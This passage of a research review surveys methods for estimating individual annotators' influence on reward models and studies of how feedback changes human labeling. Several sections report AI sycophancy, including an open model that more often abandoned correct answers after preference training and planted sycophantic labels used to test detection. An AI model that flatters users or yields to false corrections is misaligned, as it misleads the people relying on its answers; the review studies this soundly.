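As ε changes, θ must change too in order to keep this true. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

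H · (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of L. If f is the outcome of interest, the chain rule then gives the influence function:

influence on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the label's loss, ∇ℓ, measures how strongly the label pulls on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. H is large where many other labels constrain a parameter, so the same pull moves the model less on a common topic than on a rare one. The gradient of the outcome, ∇f, converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

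In the example, the only parameter is the gap between the two scores. A vote for A has a gradient of −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4. The average loss has a curvature of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the probability that A wins also rises at a rate of 0.24 as the gap widens. The influence of one vote for A on that probability is therefore −0.24 × (1/0.24) × (−0.4) = 0.4. Removing a vote means setting ε to −1/n, so removing ten votes for A lowers the probability by about 10 × 0.4/n = 4/n.

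| Comparisons | Votes for A removed | Result of refitting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5996 | 0.5996 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.360 |

The estimate follows a straight line from the current model, so it is excellent for small removals and useless for very large ones.

The calculation is much harder for real reward models. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used reward models with about 42 million trainable parameters, so the full Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. That is too many to invert, so researchers use approximations. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has found it, which is true of simple logistic regression but not of neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give some reason to trust the formula anyway, by showing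 that it can be derived without that assumption as the limit of a method that follows a long training run step by step.

### Following the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, follows the training run step by step. Each step changes the model's parameters by an amount that depends on the weight given to every example in that step. MAGIC works backwards from the finished model through all the steps and calculates how a tiny change in each example's weight would change the outcome. To test it, they removed random 1% portions of the training data, retrained, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model that they trained to follow instructions. Older methods reached 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

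*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation covers every possible removal. It takes about as much compute as training. A requester could therefore use a single calculation to estimate every annotator's influence on a chosen outcome, by adding up the scores of each person's labels.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that MAGIC can fail on long training runs. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. When the researchers limited that growth, the scores stayed finite, but their rank correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Over stretches of up to 100 steps, the correlation was mostly above 0.85. Training a reward model usually takes far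 fewer steps than training a language model from scratch, so MAGIC may work there, but a requester would have to check.

More importantly for individual annotators, they found almost no agreement when they ranked the same blocks of training data by influence in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09). So if the requester had trained on the same labels in a different order, a list of Ruth's ten most influential labels might have been completely different. Broad types of data had much more consistent effects. After losing all the worked examples, a model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after losing an equally large random sample. This is partly because the worked examples had the same format as the test. These experiments used arithmetic rather than human preferences, but they suggest that a requester could say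 something reliable about the effect of a large group of labels even when it can't for a single label.

### Sharing out the credit

Suppose three annotators judge the same pair of answers, all three choose A, and the requester records the majority view. Removing any one of them would leave the recorded label unchanged, so by the removal test each has zero influence, even though together they determined the label.

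The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this odd result. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) uses it to answer the question "How much is my data worth?" The calculation adds annotators one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how much each one improves the result. A person's Shapley value is their average improvement across all the orders. In the example, whoever comes first supplies the answer and the other two add nothing. Each annotator comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

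*Data Shapley* (2019) applies the Shapley value to machine learning and treats each source of data as a player, which could be an annotator instead of a label. The shares add up to the value of the whole dataset, which makes them useful for dividing a payment. But calculating them exactly requires the result for every subset of annotators, and thirty annotators have more than a billion subsets. *Data Shapley* therefore estimates the shares by adding data in randomly sampled orders, stopping once more data makes almost no difference. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) instead values data within a single run.

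A Shapley value is a share of credit, so Ruth can't learn from it what would have happened without her. It also depends on who else took part, as *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) points out, so her value could fall if the requester hired more people who think like her. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an improvement. If the requester scores the model by how well it follows company policy, an annotator who sincerely disagrees with the policy may get a negative value.

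### Testing influence on human preferences

Min and colleagues applied influence functions to the kind of labels annotators produce for RLHF. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset. The outcome f was the reward model's error on a validation set, a small collection of comparisons whose answers they trusted. A label with a high positive score had raised that error.

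First they planted mistakes in two versions of the data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one so that the longer answer won, and 4.17% in the other so that the more sycophantic answer won, meaning the one that flattered the user or agreed too readily. They then checked whether the planted labels got high scores. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted label scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other ways of scoring the labels reached about 0.6 at best. Influence functions also caught more of the planted labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms.

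An AUC of 0.80 is good for research but would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. To catch 80% of the labels with planted length bias, the method also had to flag about a third of the untouched ones. In a set of 15,000 labels, that means flagging roughly 790 biased labels and 4,700 untouched ones, so about six in seven flagged labels would be untouched.

The researchers then looked for mistakes in the original labels. Four people re-judged the 100 labels with the most harmful scores in the length test, along with 100 random ones, without seeing the original choices. They disagreed with 47 of the flagged labels and 13 of the random ones. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. This is strong evidence that the scores pick up something real. However, two of the four judges had co-written the paper, and the judges agreed with 38 of the 100 flagged labels in the length test and called another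 15 a tie.

Finally, Min and colleagues simulated giving an annotator guidance. An expert, "Alice", labeled about 430 pairs of answers, and a novice, "Bob", labeled 8,218. Both relied on scores that real people had given the answers for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they weighted the scores differently. Bob, for instance, rewarded long answers, which Alice penalized. The researchers calculated how each of Bob's labels affected the reward model's error on Alice's pairs, sorted his labels into a better and a worse half, and used an algorithm to find new weights that separated the two halves. With these weights, Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the resulting reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2%.

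No human annotator received any of this feedback. Bob is a list of four numbers that an algorithm replaced with better ones, so the simulation doesn't test whether a person would misunderstand a score, take offence at it or decide that Alice is wrong. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators wouldn't update on thousands of scores at once and might judge qualities such as correctness differently from an expert, and they call for experiments with people. Their simulation shows that the scores contain information that could improve labels, but not that people would be able or willing to use it.

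### How far to trust the scores

Approximating the Hessian adds an error of unknown size. Min and colleagues cite a worst-case bound that grows with the size of the model's layers, and they note that measuring the real error would require an exact calculation that is infeasible for large language models. Ilyas and Engstrom did not test this particular approximation, but the older methods they tested failed, which is a reason for caution. A score can be good enough to find suspicious labels in bulk and still be a bad estimate of the effect of removing one of them. Some methods also make random choices that add noise to the scores. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates this noise from the randomness of training and notes that researchers commonly average several independent sets of scores to reduce it.

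Min and colleagues' scores also depend heavily on the validation set. When they looked for length bias using comparisons in which the longer answer was better, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.202, far worse than guessing, because the method tended to count the planted labels as helpful. The AUC was 0.620 with a validation set from another dataset that had different kinds of prompts. Correcting the labels that the method flagged raised the reward model's accuracy from 50% to as much as 64% on comparisons where the short answer was better, but lowered it from 45% to 38% where the long answer was better.

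Whether Ruth's label helped the model depends largely on who chooses the validation set. Her "harmful" label may appear to damage the model if the company's policy team writes the set, but improve it if people the slur insults write it. Both scores could be accurate. A report that told Ruth she had "reduced model quality" without naming the validation set would present the requester's opinion as a measurement.

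### Labels that matter only together

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The researchers asked the model factual questions and then told it that its correct answers were wrong. It gave in 12% of the time before it was trained on preference pairs and 32% of the time afterwards.

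Yet they could not find the pairs responsible. Of about 260,000 pairs in the dataset, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly backing down. The researchers used an attribution method to find the pairs most associated with the behaviour, but removing up to 60,000 of them had only a weak effect. In one part of the data, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small one all the rejected answers. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in that part, the rate fell from 35% to 0.6%. The pairs caused the behaviour through a faint pattern across the whole set.

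AI systems wrote and ranked these answers, so the study doesn't show how often the same thing happens with human labels. But if thousands of annotators each slightly prefer the more agreeable of two answers, nobody's labels would look unusual, and removing any one person's would make no visible difference. Reports telling each annotator that their labels had no visible effect would be accurate, but they would omit the most important fact, which is that the labels together made the model more agreeable.

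### From the reward model to the chatbot

All the results on human labels so far stop at the reward model, before the reinforcement learning that it guides. A rollout is an answer that the main model generates in that stage, together with its score. Removing a rollout changes the next update to the model, which changes the answers it generates afterwards and therefore later updates. Methods designed for a fixed dataset don't account for this loop. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles it by measuring influence only within a single round of training.

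In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow the effect across several rounds. They found rollouts in a simulated moon-landing task that looked harmful at first but helped in the long run. Their scores beat the simpler kind, but the rank correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2 on two simulated robot tasks. They also used the scores to discard bad rollouts while training a language model to be less toxic, which made training more than three times as fast. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters rollouts in a similar way. An engineer can benefit from a weak signal like this because occasionally throwing away a good rollout does little harm, but an annotator who wants to know what her own labels did needs a much better signal.

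Liu and colleagues got almost the same scores when they ignored the effect on later answers, but this may not hold elsewhere. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that when a model generates its own later training data, replaying the recorded data is not, in general, enough to determine one observation's effect. In one of the paper's examples, the effect estimated by replay has the opposite sign from the true effect.

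*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal taught a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving some early rollouts a bonus for doing so. Evidence for the cause came from an earlier, closely matched experiment, in which removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining clearly weakened the behaviour, while removing random ones had no effect. The attribution methods scored more than four times better than chance, but ranking training steps by the size of their updates, without reference to the behaviour, worked about as well. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual rollouts, the results changed between training runs and between two batches of answers from the same model.

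Ruth is one step further away, because her label affected the rollouts only through the reward model. A requester tracing her effect on the chatbot would have to estimate how her label changed each rollout's score and then how the changed scores altered the training, with errors at both stages. Developers who train directly on pairs of answers avoid this problem, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the influence function for a single pair in such training. But later stages of training can still strengthen or undo the pair's effect.

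*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at each stage of training and found that much of their sycophancy was present before any training on preference data, and that this training often made little or no difference. The effect probably depends on the data, which could explain why the OLMo 3 result seems to conflict with this one. Blank and colleagues themselves saw sycophancy fall slightly during preference training in another open model, Tülu 3. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating than the rejected ones on average, often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So annotators may have had little to do with a chatbot's flattery.

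### What an impact report could truthfully say

A requester that has kept a record of who gave which label can still tell Ruth how many of her labels it used, whether a reviewer changed any, which reward model it trained on them, and whether that reward model helped to train a released product. None of this requires estimating her effect on the model, and it would answer many annotators' first question, which is whether anyone used their work at all.

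The requester could also measure the effect of a group. It could retrain the reward model several times without the labels from everyone who worked on slurs, and several times without an equal number of random labels, and compare the two. Reward models can be cheap enough for this. Min and colleagues trained theirs on a single graphics processor. An honest report to Ruth might then read as follows, with invented numbers:

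> We used 412 of your 600 labels to train a reward model for our current chatbot. You were one of 40 people who labeled answers containing slurs. We tested the reward model on 500 comparisons written by our policy team. It agreed with the team 74% of the time when trained with your group's labels, and 68 to 71% of the time when trained without them, depending on the training run. We can't separate your own effect from chance, and we haven't measured how your group changed the chatbot's answers.

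The report names the test and who wrote it, gives a range, and states what the requester doesn't know. It could also list a few of Ruth's labels with unusually high influence scores, as long as it presented them as labels worth a second look and not as mistakes. More precise personal scores would be misleading with current methods, and they would also show an annotator which labels to change to steer the model.

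On a project with 50,000 annotators, the average person contributes 0.002% of the labels, so most individual effects will be too small to detect even if the methods improve. The exceptions will mostly be people who label rare subjects, work on small specialised models, or write the rubrics and validation sets used to judge everyone else's labels. For them, a personal estimate may be worth the cost of retraining. If Ruth asks whether she personally made the chatbot less likely to repeat slurs, the requester should tell her that it doesn't know.

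## Do people label better when they know the purpose or see the effect?

A report like Ruth's would take the requester time and computing to produce, so the requester will want to know whether reading it would make her a better annotator. That could depend on whether she learns what her labels are for, that somebody used them, or what the model learned from them. Learning any of these might change whether she takes the job, how many labels she gives or how good they are, and an experiment may show one of these effects without the others.

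The evidence comes from people whose work only resembles rating a chatbot's answers. Some were paid to label medical images, tweets or census records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Volunteers rated films or fact-checking notes, and others compared routes in a simple game.

### Telling people what the work is for

*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to mark the centres of cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. One group watched a training video that thanked them and explained that these were tumour cells, and that researchers had more images than they could label and needed help from ordinary people. A second group got the same instructions without the thanks or the explanation, in a video that called the cells only "objects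 of interest". A third group, the "shredded" condition, was warned that nobody would record their labels and then saw the second group's video. The first image paid ten cents, the next nine, and so on down to two cents, and workers could stop after any image.

| | Told about tumour cells | Told nothing | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
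| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Knowing the purpose made people somewhat more willing to start and much more likely to keep going, but it did not clearly make them more accurate. The last row of the table averages over workers. When the researchers instead counted every image equally and adjusted for country, accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. American workers improved by about four points, but that result was only borderline statistically significant.

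The warning had the opposite pattern of effects. It barely changed how many images people labeled, but by the same calculation it lowered their accuracy by 7.2 points. Chandler and Kapelner point out that workers who expect nobody to check their labels have no reason to be careful. Workers who finished the task under the warning did not rate it as less meaningful than the second group did, which also suggests that they were careless rather than discouraged. Honest reporting would also reveal that many labels go unused, but only after the work was done. An annotator who learns in June that the requester dropped her March labels still expected someone to check them when she made them.

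Almost everybody approves of the purpose in this experiment, but in the 2025 survey of American data workers, about half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. Hearing this confirmed might well make some of them leave. That would be a loss for the requester, but the workers would be making an informed choice, which is the point of consent. A requester that wants only the extra output has an incentive to advertise its noble purposes and keep quiet about the others, and doing so might also save money. The workers who knew about the tumour cells earned slightly less per hour than the others, $1.34 against $1.41 and $1.49, probably in part because more of them went on to label the images that paid less, though these differences were small enough to be chance.

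Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) found more encouraging evidence on accuracy in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance in Crowdsourcing Markets*. Earlier research had found that higher pay generally makes workers more willing to accept a task or faster at it. They suspected that presenting a task as a way of helping others might also improve the quality of the work, and their Mechanical Turk experiment supported this. Together with the tumour study, their result suggests that knowing the purpose may improve accuracy, but not reliably.

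We can't learn much from either result about labels like Ruth's. The centre of a cell is in the same place whatever the image is for, but whether a chatbot should repeat a slur depends on whether the chatbot is for children or for historians of racism. Ruth therefore needs to know the purpose to answer the question.

### What counts as a better label?

Suppose Ruth marks the slur harmful and still finds it harmful a day later, after thinking it over, but the company's policy team and six in ten of the other annotators think it acceptable. If feedback leads her to write "acceptable", her label improves on two common measures, agreement with experts and agreement with other annotators, but gets worse on a third, because it no longer records what she thinks.

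If an annotator is standing in for the designers, the measure that matters is her agreement with the policy team. If she is giving evidence about what people like her find offensive, it is agreement with her own considered view. Agreement with other annotators is the easiest measure to use because it needs no expert and no second interview, but it is only a proxy for the other two, since people who all misread the instructions in the same way will still agree with each other.

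In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016) asked 1,135 Mechanical Turk workers to name the main emotion in ten tweets. All the workers earned $0.50 and could earn another $0.10. The researchers described the bonus in six ways but did not vary the purpose of the work. One group could earn the bonus by showing "an additional effort", another by satisfying the researchers' experts, another by agreeing with other workers, and another by giving answers that were novel but also agreed with those of other workers.

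On easy tweets, the wording of the bonus made no difference. On sarcastic or confusing ones, the instruction to be both agreeable and novel produced the most agreement among workers, and the appeal to effort produced the least. But the researchers had no independent answer key, so they counted a label as correct if it was the most popular one for that tweet, or at least half as popular. A worker who was the only one to notice a joke would be marked wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the description of a bonus can make people's answers more alike on hard cases, but not that it makes them more accurate.

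### Showing people what their ratings are worth

MovieLens is a site that recommends films based on its members' ratings. Rashid, Ling and colleagues (2006), in *Motivating Participation by Displaying the Value of Contribution*, showed each of 160 members a personal list of 150 films the member had probably seen, each marked with between half a smiley face and three smileys. In four groups, the smileys indicated how much a rating would improve the site's recommendations for, respectively, the member, all users, fans of the kinds of film the member liked, and fans of kinds the member didn't like. In a fifth group, the smileys showed only how likely the member was to have seen the film.

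| Who would benefit | Probability of rating a film |
|---|---|
| Fans of films the member likes | 15.8% |
| All MovieLens users | 10.2% |
| No beneficiary shown | 7.4% |
| The member | 7.2% |
| Fans of films the member dislikes | 5.9% |

Together, the groups that saw a beneficiary rated more films, but nearly all of the gain came from two of the four displays. The other two did no better than showing no beneficiary. Members who saw the value to themselves were the most enthusiastic about keeping the smileys, yet they rated few films. Rashid and colleagues suggest that these members didn't believe the claim, since long-standing users may have noticed that their recommendations stopped improving after a couple of hundred ratings. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, members contributed less when emails told them how valuable their ratings were, perhaps because they felt pushed.

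The experiment measured how willing members were to rate and how many ratings they gave, but not whether the ratings were careful or honest. The smileys showed a rating's predicted value, based on a statistical model that explained about 38% of the variation in past gains, rather than its actual effect. MovieLens members are also volunteers who use the product, whereas most of the GlobalLogic raters in the Guardian investigation avoided chatbots.

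The result about beneficiaries is probably the most useful for annotators. An annotator is unlikely to believe that she changed a chatbot used by a billion people, and she would usually be right. A requester could instead tell her that her group's labels helped the chatbot answer questions from, for example, newly diagnosed cancer patients. She may care about those patients, and the requester can check whether the claim is true.

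### Showing people what the model has learned

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, came closest to letting annotators watch a model learn. In active learning, an algorithm selects the examples where the model's predictions are least certain, and a person labels them. The researchers paid 36 Mechanical Turk workers to judge from census records whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. They split the workers into three groups of twelve. The first group only gave their own answers. The second saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right. The third did the same, but also saw a bar chart of the five features that had counted most for or against the prediction, such as occupation or marital status. The second and third groups were therefore judging an AI system's outputs for pay, though a yes-or-no prediction about income is much simpler than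 a chatbot's answer.

Each worker labeled 20 records for a model trained on almost no data and 20 for one already trained on about 200 labels. The model retrained after every answer.

| | No prediction shown | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' accuracy, new model | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Workers' accuracy, trained model | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| New model's accuracy after 20 labels | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
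| Trained model's accuracy after 20 labels | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

On average, the display made no reliable difference to how much the models improved. But compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the explanation helped people who had done well in a practice round and hurt people who had done badly. The weaker workers became more likely to accept a wrong prediction. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people who see a suggested answer first drift towards it. Confident workers can check the explanation, but unsure workers may simply find it persuasive.

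A requester pays for human labels to correct the model. If annotators copy the model's mistakes, the next version will learn them again, with what looks like human approval. Ghai and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the model's explanation. A requester could likewise send an impact report only after a batch of work is finished.

The explanations did have two benefits. Workers who saw them gave the new model a trust score of 2.4 out of 5 and the trained one 3.0, so they could tell roughly how good each one was. Workers who saw no prediction gave the new model 3.1, although it was little better than chance when they started. The explanations also drew out objections that workers can't express through a label alone. Almost half of the 258 comments on the explanations had too little detail to use, but 81 asked for a feature to count for more or less.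 Others questioned whether a feature belonged there at all, including one that read, "not sure why females would be rated negatively".

None of this was quite impact feedback. Each chart explained one prediction, and workers had to infer their own labels' effects from the changes between charts. One worker complained that the weight on the same job kept jumping back and forth. No comparable chart exists for a large language model. Min and colleagues' simulated guidance was based on the effect of each label, but no person saw it.

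### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

A requester might instead show annotators how the training algorithm will interpret their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared two short stretches of driving. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, while the other makes three moves straight towards it. The first scores −2 and the second −3, so a person who adds up points prefers the first, while a person who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second. If the algorithm is built on the assumption that people add up points, it will misinterpret the choices of everyone who judges the decisions.

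The researchers tried to move people towards one way of judging or the other:

- When they displayed the relevant number beside each route, people's choices moved towards it in both cases. Each group had about 40 people.
- When they taught people to work the number out for themselves, both groups of ten shifted as well.
- When they taught people in one game and tested them in another, the habit of adding up points carried over but the habit of judging decisions did not, perhaps because the training was tiring.
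- When they changed only the question, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards adding up points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. These groups had nine people each.

Conforming labels usually led to a better-trained system, but not always. People whom the researchers taught to add up points did so, but the algorithm learned worse from their choices than from those of untrained people.

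The finding that a few words in the question can change the answers supports Coyne's advice that requesters say whose standard an annotator should apply. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had first taught everyone the point values, so the researchers knew what people were supposed to want and changed only how people expressed it. No one can give Ruth point values for slurs, so training her to answer in a particular way might change how she reports her view or might replace the view itself, and a requester who saw only the labels couldn't tell which. The researchers also note that the different ways of judging mostly agree when people compare single chatbot answers, and they expect their method to matter more for longer tasks.

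### Community Notes: a score for agreeing

X, formerly Twitter, already gives raters a form of feedback in its Community Notes programme, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The programme has about 1.3 million contributors, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). People wrote most of what the raters judge, but AI systems now write some of the notes, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines how raters' feedback affects those notes.

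A note appears in public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The programme's model breaks each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support and its helpfulness stays low. In the version researchers have studied, X publishes a note when its helpfulness reaches 0.4.

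In September 2022, Twitter introduced a personal score called Rating Impact. New contributors start at zero and must reach five before they can write notes. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when a contributor rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets, and falls when the rating is the opposite. A rating that determined a note's status raises the score no more than one that merely matched it, so the score does not measure how much a rating changed the outcome, despite its name.

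The programme also used a related score to decide whose ratings to count. *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of Community Notes' documentation, defines it as the share of a rater's eligible ratings that matched the final result, less a penalty for endorsing abusive notes. The second, decisive round of scoring excluded raters who scored below 0.66. A rater with 60 matches in 100 eligible ratings and no penalty would score 0.60, so that round would ignore her ratings. If she had correctly guessed the result on six of the other forty notes and voted that way, she would have scored 0.66 and her ratings would have counted. She would have had to predict those results rather than copy them, because ratings were eligible only if she made them before she could have known the outcome.

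The score therefore rewards guessing the consensus, and rewards sincere raters only when they agree with it. It is less clear whether guessing is dishonest. According to the documentation, contributors get more weight if they are good at identifying what people with different points of view will find helpful. A forecast is a sincere answer if raters are being asked to do that, but a kind of strategic labeling if they are being asked whether they find the note helpful themselves. The "Helpful" button doesn't make clear which question raters should answer, just as the meaning of "harmless" was unclear in InstructGPT.

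Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs that raters had started guessing. They rebuilt the programme's estimates of everyone's viewpoint from its public data for June 2022 to May 2023. After the score arrived, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how the rater scored it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the share among other raters.

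The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity. In their model, a rater's answer is a weighted average of a private opinion and the expected consensus:

answer = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus.

If Ruth privately rates a note 1, expects the consensus to be 0, and has a ρ of 0.6, she reports 0.6. They assume ρ falls as notes become more controversial. They prove that the programme can recover a note's true helpfulness from enough raters if ρ is 1, and argue that its estimates become biased if ρ is lower.

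The model is plausible, but the data don't show that it explains what happened. There was no control group without the score, and other things changed at about the same time. The programme relaxed its definition of a helpful note, its membership was growing, and Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The programme also wanted ratings to depend less on raters' politics. A conservative who starts to consider whether liberals would find a note useful would produce the same fall in correlation as one who is bluffing to keep a good score. The retreat from notes on controversial subjects is harder to explain as an improvement, because misleading posts on those subjects probably do the most harm.

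Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are, given their usual viewpoint, instead of by how often they agree with the result, so a consistent dissenter would keep her influence. In a test on later data, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the average error by about 6%. The method removes the direct reward for agreeing, but it doesn't measure whether raters are right. A rater who always supports her own side is also very predictable, while one who weighs each note on its merits may not be.

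ISD reports that participation has been roughly flat for two years and suspects that contributors have too little incentive, since many notes get few or no ratings and contributors rarely see tangible impact. The programme may therefore have put pressure on raters without showing them that their work matters. A vendor that copied it would show annotators an agreement percentage as a measure of their impact. This would cost the vendor little, but annotators who need the next job would learn to aim for the percentage. A report on which model used the labels and what the group changed would give them much less to aim for, although some people may still change their answers because they know that a model is learning from them.

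### The experiment a vendor could run

A vendor could test all this on its own annotators. It could randomly assign them to four groups, with the same pay and checking for each. The first would be told nothing, the second the purpose, the third the purpose and how their labels were used, and the fourth all of that and what the model learned. The vendor would record how many annotators stayed, how much work they did, and how often they agreed with an expert and with one another. To measure sincerity, it could ask them to judge some of the same answers again a month later, with more time and a promise that nobody would score their replies.

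The vendor would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point improvement in accuracy. This assumes that annotators' accuracy varies as much as that of the workers who marked tumour cells, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. University researchers would struggle to recruit 2,800 professional annotators for the four groups, but a laboratory the size of Anthropic already uses many times that number.

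## Do people change their answers to steer a model they know they are training?

An annotator who knows that her labels train a chatbot has a new reason to choose one answer over another, which is to influence how the chatbot treats other people. Vendors can't easily tell whether annotators act on this reason, because nobody knows how the same people would have answered if they hadn't known about the training. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have tested the idea with a bargaining game.

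### Turning down money to teach a machine

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum such as $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, but people often refuse offers below about 30% of the total. A prominent theory is that low offers make them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

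In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people online to play 24 rounds each, responding to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session, and reminded them on every round with a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". They told the other 103 nothing about training.

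The informed group rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3. The two groups treated the fairer offers about the same. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no clear difference.

Players may have rejected unfair offers for their own later gain. The follow-up session paid a bonus three times as large, so a player might refuse $2 now to get better offers when they were worth more. To test this, the second experiment, with 335 people, added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected unfair offers just as often as the people training an AI for themselves.

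The table gives the fall in acceptance compared with the uninformed group, in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics and group sizes.

| | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, AI they would meet | 0.36 | No clear difference |
| Second experiment, AI they would meet | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second experiment, AI only others would meet | 0.69 | 0.29 |

With a difference of 0.36, a randomly chosen informed player would accept fewer unfair offers than a randomly chosen uninformed one about 60% of the time. With a difference of 0.69, that rises to about 69%. The first two rows come from the same set-up, so the gap between them suggests that the true size of the effect is still uncertain.

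Players who rejected unfair offers gave up real money, but very little. The bonus was 5% of a player's winnings from one randomly chosen round. Each player got twelve unfair offers, worth $24 in total, and rejecting them all cost an average of five cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might act differently with more at stake. They also point out that players who trained an AI for strangers may have hoped that strangers were doing the same for them.

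### After the training stops

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same effect across five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People often behave better when they feel watched, so in one version the researchers removed the webcam icon. The informed players still gave up money, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The first two designs the article describes are the same as those in the 2023 paper, so the two papers may share data and may not amount to seven independent experiments.

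The researchers also invited people back two or three days later and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier kept rejecting unfair offers at the higher rate, although the first session had lasted only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Thinking about what an AI should offer may instead have changed people's minds about what they should accept. Either way, annotators who are told about training on one project may keep answering differently on the next, even if the requester doesn't mention training again.

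In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers ran three experiments to test whether people choose deliberately or by intuition. This time the AI would learn to be a responder, and the participants or other people would make offers to it later. To maximise their own money, participants should have accepted every offer, which would earn them cash now and teach the AI to accept low offers. A later proposer could keep $9 if the AI had learned to accept $1, but at most $6 if it had learned to refuse anything below $4. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that participants relied more on intuition.

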